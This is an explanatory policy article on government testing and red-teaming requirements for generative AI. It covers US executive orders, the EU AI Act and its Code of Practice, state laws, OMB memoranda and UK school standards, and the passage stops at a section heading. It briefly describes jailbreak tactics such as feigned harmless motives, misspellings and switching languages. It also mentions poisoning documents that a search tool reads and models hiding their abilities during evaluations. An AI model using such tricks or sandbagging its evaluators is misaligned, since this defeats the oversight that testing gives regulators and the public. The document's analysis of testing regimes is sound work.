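# Testing and red-teaming requirements for generative AI in government policy: what they can and cannot establish

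## What do testing and red-teaming mean, and how did they enter government policy?

Testing requirements for generative AI are rules or official requests that a developer, or a public body that uses AI, examine a generative model and in some cases report the results. A generative model produces text, images, audio, video or code in response to an input. Many of these requirements concern pre-deployment testing, which takes place before a model's release or use. Many also specify red-teaming, a structured attempt to find flaws in a system by acting as an adversary or a careless user would. Red-teaming came from the military and from computer security. It entered American AI policy within a few months in 2023, first through companies' promises to the White House and then through a presidential order, when practitioners had not agreed on what an exercise should contain.

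### Models, systems and kinds of test

Suppose a welfare agency puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about housing benefit, using a model probably licensed from a developer. Claimants use a system, which is a model together with its instructions, tools, filters and interface. Here the agency writes the instructions, a search tool fetches the benefit rules, a filter blocks some answers, and the interface is a chat window. Any of these parts can cause a wrong answer. The model may misread a rule, or it may correctly read last year's version because the search tool fetched the wrong one. A good test result for the model is therefore only part of the evidence the agency needs that the chatbot will answer correctly.

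A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. For the agency, it might be 500 past questions from claimants, each with an answer that a caseworker has checked. Anyone can rerun it and compare two models on equal terms, but it covers only the problems its designers thought of. Red-teamers read each reply, adjust their approach and look for failures that nobody listed beforehand, which makes one exercise hard to compare with another.

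*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's account of its own practice, says red-teaming aims to go beyond safety benchmarks for models by imitating real attacks on complete systems. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta argue that much of the industry works more narrowly, concentrating on flaws in individual models and neglecting the users, tools and institutions around them. They want teams to work on both levels, and to start the system-level work at the planning stage, when someone can still ask whether the task needs AI at all. In the welfare agency's case, a developer's red-team report on the model would not cover the agency's own search tool.

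Tests also differ in what they measure. A capability test measures what a model can do when testers prompt and equip it well. The agency's testers might give the chatbot the full text of the rules and a carefully worded case, such as a part-time worker with two children and a lodger, and check whether it can work out the correct payment. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The testers might leave out the lodger's rent and count how often the chatbot asks for the missing figure and how often it makes one up. A safeguard test measures how well refusals, filters and monitoring withstand misuse. A tester might pose as a caseworker and try to get the chatbot to reveal another claimant's address.

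A good result on one of these tests does not mean the system will do well on the others. A chatbot that can calculate every payment correctly may still invent a figure that a claimant leaves out. A refusal is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because a user who gets around the refusal can use whatever capability the model has.

Writing on policy does not always distinguish testing a model's propensities from testing its safeguards. Andrew Eichen, in an article for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes red-teaming as a test of a model's "propensity" to produce harmful content, but lists methods such as pretending to have a harmless reason for a harmful request, which mostly tests safeguards. The share of tricks that succeed is weak evidence of how the model treats people who are not trying to trick it.

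Testers also need a threat model, a statement of who might cause which harm, with what access, skill and resources. One threat model for the benefits chatbot might describe a fraudster with no technical training who has only the public chat window and wants help with a false income statement. Another might describe a contractor who can edit the documents that the search tool reads. The two require different testers, access and amounts of time, and an exercise based on the fraudster does not show whether the contractor could cause harm. A report that testers found no problems therefore means very little unless the reader knows which threat model they used.

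Vague threat models can narrow the range of attacks that testers try. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six early exercises and found that developers tended to set broad targets, such as any "harmful" behaviour, in the hope of getting varied attacks. Some testers with little time instead kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce.

### From war games to language models

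The "red" in "red-teaming" comes from Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812. Majumdar and colleagues recount that blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US government, ran simulations in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The US military was formally using the term "red team" by the 1960s.

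An exercise of this kind is useful only if the red team is free to win. According to a US military doctrine note quoted by the Federation of American Scientists in *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, a red team can succeed only if it is independent of the main planners and the intelligence staff. The note recommends separate approval chains for the two groups' findings, even where both study the same problem. Millennium Challenge 2002, at the time the most ambitious and costly military simulation in American history, became the standard cautionary example. Zenko (2015) writes in *Millennium Challenge* that controversy broke out when the red team learned that the organisers had scripted the results so that US forces would win.

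Red-teaming spread to computer security in the 1980s. Majumdar and colleagues credit the first such teams to the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, where independent evaluators played the attacker against classified computer systems. In the 1990s companies hired similar groups, called "tiger teams", and after the attacks of September 2001 the practice spread through government, often with physical break-ins and deception of staff added to the technical work. Security specialists distinguish red-teaming, which starts from a particular adversary and maps the weaknesses that adversary could use, from penetration testing, which tries to break into a particular system. Feffer and colleagues repeat an older warning from the security literature that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one will share less about their weak points. This is a concern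 for laws that require red-teaming, because people may then treat it as an audit.

When red-teaming moved from computer security to AI, its results became harder to judge. In computer security, it is usually clear whether a tester broke in, because they either got the file or did not. With a language model, somebody has to decide whether an answer counts as harmful, and reasonable judges can disagree.

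Developers began to red-team language models in earnest around 2022. According to Majumdar and colleagues, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, the DEF CON hacker conference hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise yet. The six exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, including work by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, differed widely. Some developers ran a single round, while others used early rounds to choose targets for later ones. Depending on the exercise, the testers were hand-picked experts, paid crowdworkers, conference visitors or a second language model. Three of the six exercises led to published examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had found. Anthropic went furthest, releasing a full set of 38,961 attacks.

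Regulators still had a reason to like the method. Older machine-learning systems usually make predictions that an examiner can score against known outcomes. A generative model produces open-ended material, and a small change in the wording of a prompt can change the output. Eichen argues in the IAPP article that governments facing this difficulty can skip numerical standards, list the outcomes that worry them most and have independent testers look for those. This appeals to officials who must write a rule before the science has settled, but it leaves most of the decisions to whoever designs the exercise.

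### The company commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's text of the commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), opens with a promise of internal and external red-teaming. The companies promised to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, the effects of connecting models to tools and physical systems, models' ability to copy themselves, and societal risks such as bias. They also promised public reports that would include the results of adversarial testing.

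Most of the seven companies already ran red-team exercises with their own staff, but this was the first time all of them had agreed to let outside experts test their systems before release, according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*. Officials presented the package as a "bridge to regulation". An Associated Press report, which PBS carried as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

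Their scope was narrower than the headlines suggested. Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, and the text listed GPT-4 and Claude 2 among existing models. The seven companies had therefore not promised to red-team the products people were using that summer. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a September version for a further group of companies, instead covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best. That change mattered for firms behind the leaders, whose next model might not have surpassed the industry frontier.

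The July text described evaluation, including red-teaming, as "an open area of scientific inquiry". It stated that weaknesses may remain even after robust red-teaming, and for that reason committed the companies to bounties or contests for outsiders who report flaws.

### Executive Order 14110

Three months later, the federal government moved from promises to a legal duty with Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order defined red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" to find weaknesses in an AI system, "often" in a controlled environment and with the developers, and "most often" carried out by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. Words like "often" set no minimum, so a company could claim to meet the definition by giving five employees an afternoon with a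 chatbot, or by giving a group of biologists three months with a version of the model that had no refusals.

The order's examples of flaws covered just as wide a range, from discriminatory outputs to "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", limitations and misuse, so one term covers capability, propensity and safeguard tests without distinguishing them. According to Feffer and colleagues, a regulator would still need to decide which risks red-teaming can be expected to catch, who besides the developer should take part and with what resources, how testers should document and report what they find, and whether red-teaming is enough without other kinds of evaluation. The definition also attached no consequence to a finding, so a developer could record a serious flaw and still release the model.

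Researchers and company staff discussed many of the same issues at a workshop in February 2024. The resulting paper, Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), adds the questions of whether the test covers the model alone or the system around it, and whether the testers' time and computing power match those of a real adversary. Feffer and colleagues were more critical. They accept red-teaming as a useful umbrella term, but think that offering it as an answer to every worry about AI safety verges on "security theater".

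The order's drafters meant the definition to be read alongside more detailed guidelines for red-teaming, and they gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement and standards agency, 270 days to produce them. But the reporting duty was due after 90 days, before the guidelines had to be ready.

That duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support the national defence. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", broadly trained models that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards to keep users from the dangerous ability, so a high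 refusal rate did not exempt a company from reporting.

Companies had to report on their training activities, on who held the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs) and how the weights were protected, and on the model's results in red-team tests. Until NIST issued its guidance, the test results to be reported were those from any red-teaming the company had done on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order set no pass mark, and during this interim period it did not require companies to run such tests. The IAPP article describes developers as "required to red team their systems", which goes further than the order's text.

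Officials also spoke in stronger terms. When the duty took effect in January 2024, the White House adviser Ben Buchanan told Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before release and that companies "need to meet that bar". Boak reported that the companies had agreed on categories of tests but did not yet have to follow a shared standard.

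The duty applied to few companies. Until a better criterion was set, the order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a company knows the figure before it tests anything. Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports in the Federal Register, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and said the order's minimum was above "all or virtually all models in use". A year after the order, it repeated the order's definition of red-teaming almost word for word and answered none of the open questions. It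 also promised to keep the companies' answers confidential, so the public would have learned nothing from them directly.

The proposal never became a rule; AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws, still lists it as proposed in an entry under the same title (2024). The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term. A follow-up order, published in the Federal Register (2025) on 31 January, told officials to review all agency actions taken under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. Guidance that agencies had already issued did not lapse automatically, and the revocation did not affect the companies' voluntary commitments, which had never depended on the order.

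The US government has since returned to testing, on a voluntary basis and with a different emphasis. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 relies on companies' cooperation and disclaims any mandatory licensing, as Alabama Public Radio's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety towards AI security. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that another order and an industry accord followed in September.

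## What do governments now require to be tested, and for which dangers?

Since 2 August 2026 the European Union has had the power to fine developers that fail to test their most capable models properly. The US federal government has no such power, but it has ordered a classified test for one danger, skill at hacking, and it invites companies to give it their strongest models for up to 30 days before other outsiders get them. Public bodies that buy or use AI follow separate rules, which mostly concern whether a tool does its job without harming the people it affects. China sets a numerical test, but the rules described below set no score that a model must reach. The value of the testing therefore depends heavily on what the testers look for and who reads their findings.

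### The EU's duty on the most capable models

The European testing duty comes from one clause of the EU's 2024 AI Act. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "perform model evaluation in accordance with standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. Running only benchmarks would fall short, as would red-teaming a model without keeping a record. The clause does not name a test, a score or a minimum number of testers. When the duty began on 2 August 2025, no harmonised standard set out the "standardised protocols".

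A risk counts as systemic here only if it comes from the abilities of the most powerful general-purpose models and can spread widely through the products built on them. It must also affect the EU market significantly, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A wrong answer about housing benefit from one agency's chatbot is not a systemic risk, even if it seriously harms the claimant.

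The Act presumes that a model belongs in the top category, and is therefore covered by the duty, if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the revoked US order of 2023. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, but may argue that the model does not belong in this category. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the category. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

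The duty may still apply when a company keeps a model in-house. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses that do not affect people's rights are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk. This matters because the leading developers use models that they have not released.

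Developers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, none of which requires red-teaming. An agency or school could therefore buy a product built on a smaller model that the EU's rules for model developers did not require anyone to red-team. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems may apply to the finished product, but the EU has postponed them.

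### What the Code of Practice adds

Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Developers that sign can use the Code to show that they meet Article 55, while those that don't must show compliance by other adequate means. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent large developer not to sign.

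The Code's safety and security chapter specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm**, for instance by making it much easier for a non-expert to produce a weapon.
- **Loss of control**, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence**, meaning help with large and sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical systems.
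- **Harmful manipulation**, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour across large populations or among people who take high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they decide whether each one is serious enough to count. A developer can conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, but it cannot leave out biological weapons.

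For each risk, the signatory gathers evidence about the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. The evidence includes model evaluations, such as question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming and human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model's help. The EU specifies which risks must be assessed, but each signatory defines its own risk tiers in advance, mostly as levels of capability, and explains why it would accept the risk at one tier and not at another.

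Appendix 3 of the Code sets stricter standards for the quality of tests than anything in the American rules. Evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test of whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus would lack internal validity if the model had seen the questions and answers during training, because a high score would then reflect memory. External validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the test conditions, would be doubtful if the test used multiple-choice questions but the worry was about practical laboratory work. Reproducibility requires enough detail about prompts, tools and settings for another team to get a similar result.

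The appendix also covers elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training. Signatories must try at least as hard as would be expected of people who might misuse the model, and must reduce the chance that the model hides its abilities during the test. They must also check whether safeguards work as planned and how easily someone could get around them. The Code therefore requires both capability tests and safeguard tests. It also treats a model's tendencies as a possible source of risk, so it covers propensity tests too, especially for loss of control.

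These demands are hard to enforce from the outside. A company can run a well-designed benchmark with weak elicitation and report a reassuring score, and readers would need to know a lot about the prompts and tools to notice. To address this, the Code requires signatories to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for general-purpose models, by the time they release the model. The report describes the evaluations, their results and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. The public may see only a summary, which the Code requires only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

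### What the AI Office can do with the results

Until August 2026 the AI Office could ask for cooperation but could not compel it. In May, Christoph described the powers that would begin in August as a sequence. The office can first demand documents, including evaluation results. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if a panel of independent scientists raises an alert about a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to evaluate it. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Finally, it can require the developer to comply, reduce a risk or, at the extreme, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

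The power to evaluate models directly is the most important of these for testing. The office can check whether a developer's report is coherent just by reading it, but with access to the model it can also repeat a test, change the prompts and find out whether the reported score depended on weak elicitation. Developers also have some reason to be careful if they know someone else may rerun their tests.

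Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 of the Act applies the same ceiling to developers that ignore information requests or deny access. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for these failures, 1% or €7.5 million, but the 1% figure appears in Article 99, which concerns misleading answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify products.

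The Act requires developers to evaluate their models properly and mitigate the risks they find, so a bad test result is not in itself an offence. A developer that finds its model gives expert help with nerve agents may well have complied if it adds safeguards, tests them properly and documents all of this. A developer that runs a careless test may have broken the law even if the model appears harmless. The Act also requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as activeMind.legal's *Article 55* sets out, so incidents after release can expose a poor evaluation.

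The office's capacity is a weak point. Christoph says the unit that oversees models with systemic risk is small, and that even fewer outside evaluators are qualified to assess such models. He cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. He also expects the office to treat signatories of the Code more gently, since the Commission offers them increased trust in its guidelines and warns other developers to expect more requests for information. That is a sensible use of scarce staff, but the developers with the most detailed testing promises may face fewer checks on whether they keep them.

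### Executive Order 14409 and its classified benchmark

The US federal scheme is much narrower. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". The 2023 order also listed biological weapons and self-replication as subjects for red-team reporting. The new order's test includes neither, so a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify for it.

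President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026 and gave officials 60 days to carry out section 3, which required them to develop a classified benchmarking process and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

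Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under this framework, a company can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered, and can give the government access to a covered model under rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

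The order gives the government access for up to 30 days before the company plans to release the model to those other trusted partners. Press accounts often describe this as 30 days before release, which wrongly suggests a public launch. Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, had allowed 90 days. The difference could be considerable for the hardest capability tests, where evaluators build tools around a model and let it work for hours on realistic targets.

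The order does not specify what the government will do with its access, and it does not require officials to red-team the model, test its safeguards or write a report. A benchmark of cyber skill measures capability and does not test the product's safeguards. The order attaches no penalty to a high score, and it expressly rules out using section 3 to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

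Joining the framework is voluntary, but the NSA can assess and designate a model even if its developer has not joined (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that the agency bases its decision on a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The NSA would presumably need a developer's help to test an unreleased model, but it could test a released one as any customer can.

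The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises the related objection that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency has the standing and expertise to catch a mistake. The article accepts that the benchmark should stay classified, but proposes that it be assessed by federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Outside assessment would take extra time, which is a real drawback when the window is only 30 days, but it would keep the benchmark secret without leaving the agency to check its own work.

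### The framework that nobody outside has seen

The White House finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quoted an official on 3 August who confirmed that it was complete but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and many observers had expected to read it. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A day later, Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only a select group of companies would know the details. CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

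Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the document under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case that models should undergo rigorous testing, but that the public also needs to know how officials decide and on what legal authority. The two sides reached an agreement in September about producing documents, but the government still refused to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

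The government refused to release the records in a letter of 30 October, which came with an index of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) says the index covers 60 pages, seven of which are a document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government relied partly on the national security exemption, which protects only properly classified information. Its use here is hard to reconcile with the official's remarks in August. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the matter, and the framework was still not public in early November.

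Twenty-eight of the records in the index are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government was therefore approving early users five weeks before it finished the framework. The first message is dated one day before OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, but the index does not name the models or companies.

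That launch is central to the argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that, in practice, companies now need approval under a voluntary scheme. The think tank, which is critical of the administration, points to three events in the weeks after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On 26 June OpenAI limited the GPT-5.6 launch to selected partners, saying the government had requested this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

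OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned open access, so the government's request changed what it did. But the sequence of events does not prove that OpenAI acted out of fear of export controls, and the think tank itself allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a mandatory permit scheme would need statutory authority, that the order invokes none, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose such a scheme. Even a company that could win such a case might prefer a two-week delay to suing the government, which is both its regulator and its customer.

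Companies and the public cannot tell which test results lead to which government response. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, developers have learned that the government can suspend their main products with little warning, under criteria the public has never seen. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's review as voluntary, which is correct on paper, but the stronger measures came from outside the order. Separately, six companies have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

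### State laws and the NIST profile

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models that mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. They must follow that framework and, when they release a model, publish summaries of their risk assessments and of any outside evaluators' role. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law does not prescribe a test, but a company breaks the law if it skips a test it promised in its framework. New York's RAISE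 Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. The version that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Under both laws, a company can comply with a weak test as long as it describes the test honestly.

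The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) is voluntary guidance, although people often cite it as an American testing requirement. NIST published it in July 2024 as a companion to its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The profile describes 12 risks, including help with weapons, false statements, loss of privacy, bias and environmental damage, and suggests more than 200 actions in response. Several of these actions involve red-teaming, for instance to see whether a system can resist hidden instructions in the material it reads. NIST has no power to punish anyone who ignores the suggestions.

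Readers could easily mistake the voluntary NIST profile for a binding requirement, because the 2023 executive order that told NIST to write it also contained a binding duty to report test results. Contracts and other laws can also give the profile some legal weight. If a public body writes the profile into a contract, the supplier owes the buyer whatever the contract specifies. Texas's AI law offers a defence to companies that discover their own violations through red-teaming, or through an internal review while substantially following the NIST profile. That gives companies a good reason to use the profile, but ignoring it does not in itself break the law.

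### What US agencies must test before they use AI

None of the rules for developers would establish whether the welfare agency's chatbot gives correct answers about housing benefit. For US federal agencies, memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, cover that kind of question.

OMB's memorandum M-24-10 of March 2024 required agencies to test AI that could affect people's safety or rights. They had to test these systems under conditions close to actual use, have them independently evaluated and, where rights were at stake, check for discrimination. M-24-18 extended this approach to purchasing later that year. In April 2025, OMB replaced both Biden administration memoranda with M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it.

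The replacement, M-25-21, kept more of the earlier requirements than the change of president might suggest, though it dropped the separate duty to assess discrimination. It merges the earlier categories into "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to important services. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and prepare a plan to reduce its risks, and both must reflect what the agency expects in the real world. The agency must also complete an impact assessment and have someone outside the project review it. Other minimum practices include monitoring, staff training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

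Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place for high-impact uses, and they must stop using a system that does not comply. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. Small, time-limited pilots can also proceed without all of the practices, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems.

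Suppose the welfare agency is federal and its tool calculates how much each claimant should receive. If caseworkers usually accept the figure, it is a principal basis for decisions about benefits, and the agency must test the tool. If the tool only answers questions on the website and caseworkers make every decision themselves, the agency could reasonably conclude that the tool is not high-impact. But a parent would still lose money if she never applied because the tool wrongly stated that a lodger's rent disqualified her. The definition of high-impact fits this kind of harm poorly because no caseworker has made a decision about her.

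Agencies rarely have access to the inner workings of a product they buy, and the memorandum does address this problem. Without that access, they must use other methods, such as querying the product and studying its answers, or giving test data to the supplier and getting the results back. For a generative system, querying is usually better because the agency can ask follow-up questions when an answer looks wrong, and it tests the whole system with its own instructions and search tool. If the supplier runs the test, the agency depends on the supplier's choice of settings and reveals its questions, which makes them less useful for later tests.

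M-25-21 does not explicitly require red-teaming. An agency could meet the memo's testing requirement with a well-chosen set of past cases and no adversary. For the benefits calculator, that might catch most of the errors that matter, because most claimants are not trying to trick it. But it would be a poor test of how the search tool handles the contractor from the previous section, who edits the documents the tool reads.

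In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only large language models that meet two "unbiased AI principles": truth-seeking, which includes factual accuracy and openness about uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. OMB's memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025 turned the order into contract terms and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Agencies must obtain basic documents from suppliers, including an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model or system, and provide a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. They can also request more, such as bias evaluation results.

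M-26-04 therefore relies more on paperwork than on tests. It does not define a measure of neutrality or a maximum level of error for a truth-seeking model, so two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. An agency can end the contract if the supplier does not fix a breach, and can charge the supplier for the cost of removing the model, so a supplier would want to know which prompts the agency will use and how it will judge the answers.

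### English schools

The UK's Department for Education has set expectations for the generative AI products that pupils use, and these come closer to what a user would notice. It published them in January 2025 as safety expectations for schools and colleges and reissued them a year later as product safety standards. They are guidance for England, aimed mainly at the companies that supply schools. A supplier that licenses its model from a larger developer is still responsible for showing that its product meets them.

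Under the filtering standard, for example, a product should block harmful content throughout a conversation, so a filter that works on the first message but weakens by the thirtieth would fail. The filter should also handle several languages, images, misspellings and abbreviations, and work as well on a pupil's own phone as on a school computer. Another standard covers security, including resistance to jailbreaking, in which users word their requests to get around a model's restrictions. Each of these expectations is easy to turn into a safeguard test. A tester can ask for the same forbidden material in English and Polish, with and without spelling mistakes, early and late in a long exchange, and count the failures.

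The department also expects suppliers to test with a diverse and realistic range of users and uses, and to test new versions before release. Retesting matters because suppliers often switch to a newer underlying model, and results for the old one may no longer apply. The 2026 version added standards on pupils' cognitive, emotional and social development, on mental health and on manipulation. These are harder to test before release. A tester can check in an afternoon whether a product flatters pupils or hands them a finished essay, but would need at least a year to find out whether a year of use weakens their writing.

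Like the EU's rules for models, the department's guidance sets no failure rate that would make a product unacceptable. It also leaves schools to judge suppliers' claims, and a school with one part-time technician will mostly have to take those claims on trust. But the guidance does give the technician a list of specific things to ask for and try out.

The table compares the main rules. "Bad result" means evidence of a dangerous ability, a weak safeguard or poor performance, depending on the test.

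| Rules | Who is bound | Danger sought | Kind of test | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; the Code binds only signatories | Systemic risks; the Code specifies weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation | Model evaluation, including documented adversarial testing; the Code adds demands on validity and elicitation | The developer and, through reports or on demand, the AI Office; the public sees a summary at most | A duty to reduce the risk; the AI Office can order restriction or withdrawal and fine developers for breaches |
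| US Executive Order 14409 | No developer has to give access; the NSA can designate a model without consent | Advanced cyber capabilities | Classified capability benchmark; the order does not specify tests during the access period | The government; developers "as appropriate" | Designation and a request for early access; the order contains no penalty or power to block release |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models, with the main duties on the largest | Catastrophic risks | Whatever the developer's own published framework promises | The public, in summary; the state receives incident reports | No automatic bar on release; penalties for breaking disclosure duties or the developer's own framework |
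| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies, for high-impact uses | Harm to rights, safety or access to services | Pre-deployment testing that reflects expected use; no explicit demand for red-teaming | The agency, and OMB on request | The agency must reduce the risk, and must stop a use that does not meet the minimum practices |
| OMB memorandum M-26-04 | US federal agencies that buy large language models, and their suppliers by contract | Untruthful or ideologically slanted output | Mainly a review of documents; agencies can request evaluation results | The purchasing agency | A chance to fix the breach, then possible loss of the contract |
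| UK product safety standards for schools | No direct legal duty; guidance for suppliers, schools and colleges in England | Harmful content, security failures, manipulation and harm to pupils' development | Tests with realistic users and of new versions; checks on filters and jailbreaking | The supplier, and schools that ask | No set penalty; a school can refuse or stop using the product |
| NIST AI 600-1 | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule adopts it | Twelve risks, from weapons to bias and privacy | Suggested actions, including red-teaming | Whoever the organisation chooses | Nothing under the document itself |

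## What does a red-team exercise show?

A red-team exercise can show that a system fails in a particular way, but not that it has no other flaws. The value of a clean result depends on who the testers are, what they can access, how long they have and who judges the answers. Most of the rules in the previous section leave these choices to whoever runs the exercise. Red teams have found serious flaws that developers then fixed, but some have worked for managers who wanted them to lose.

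### Planning the search

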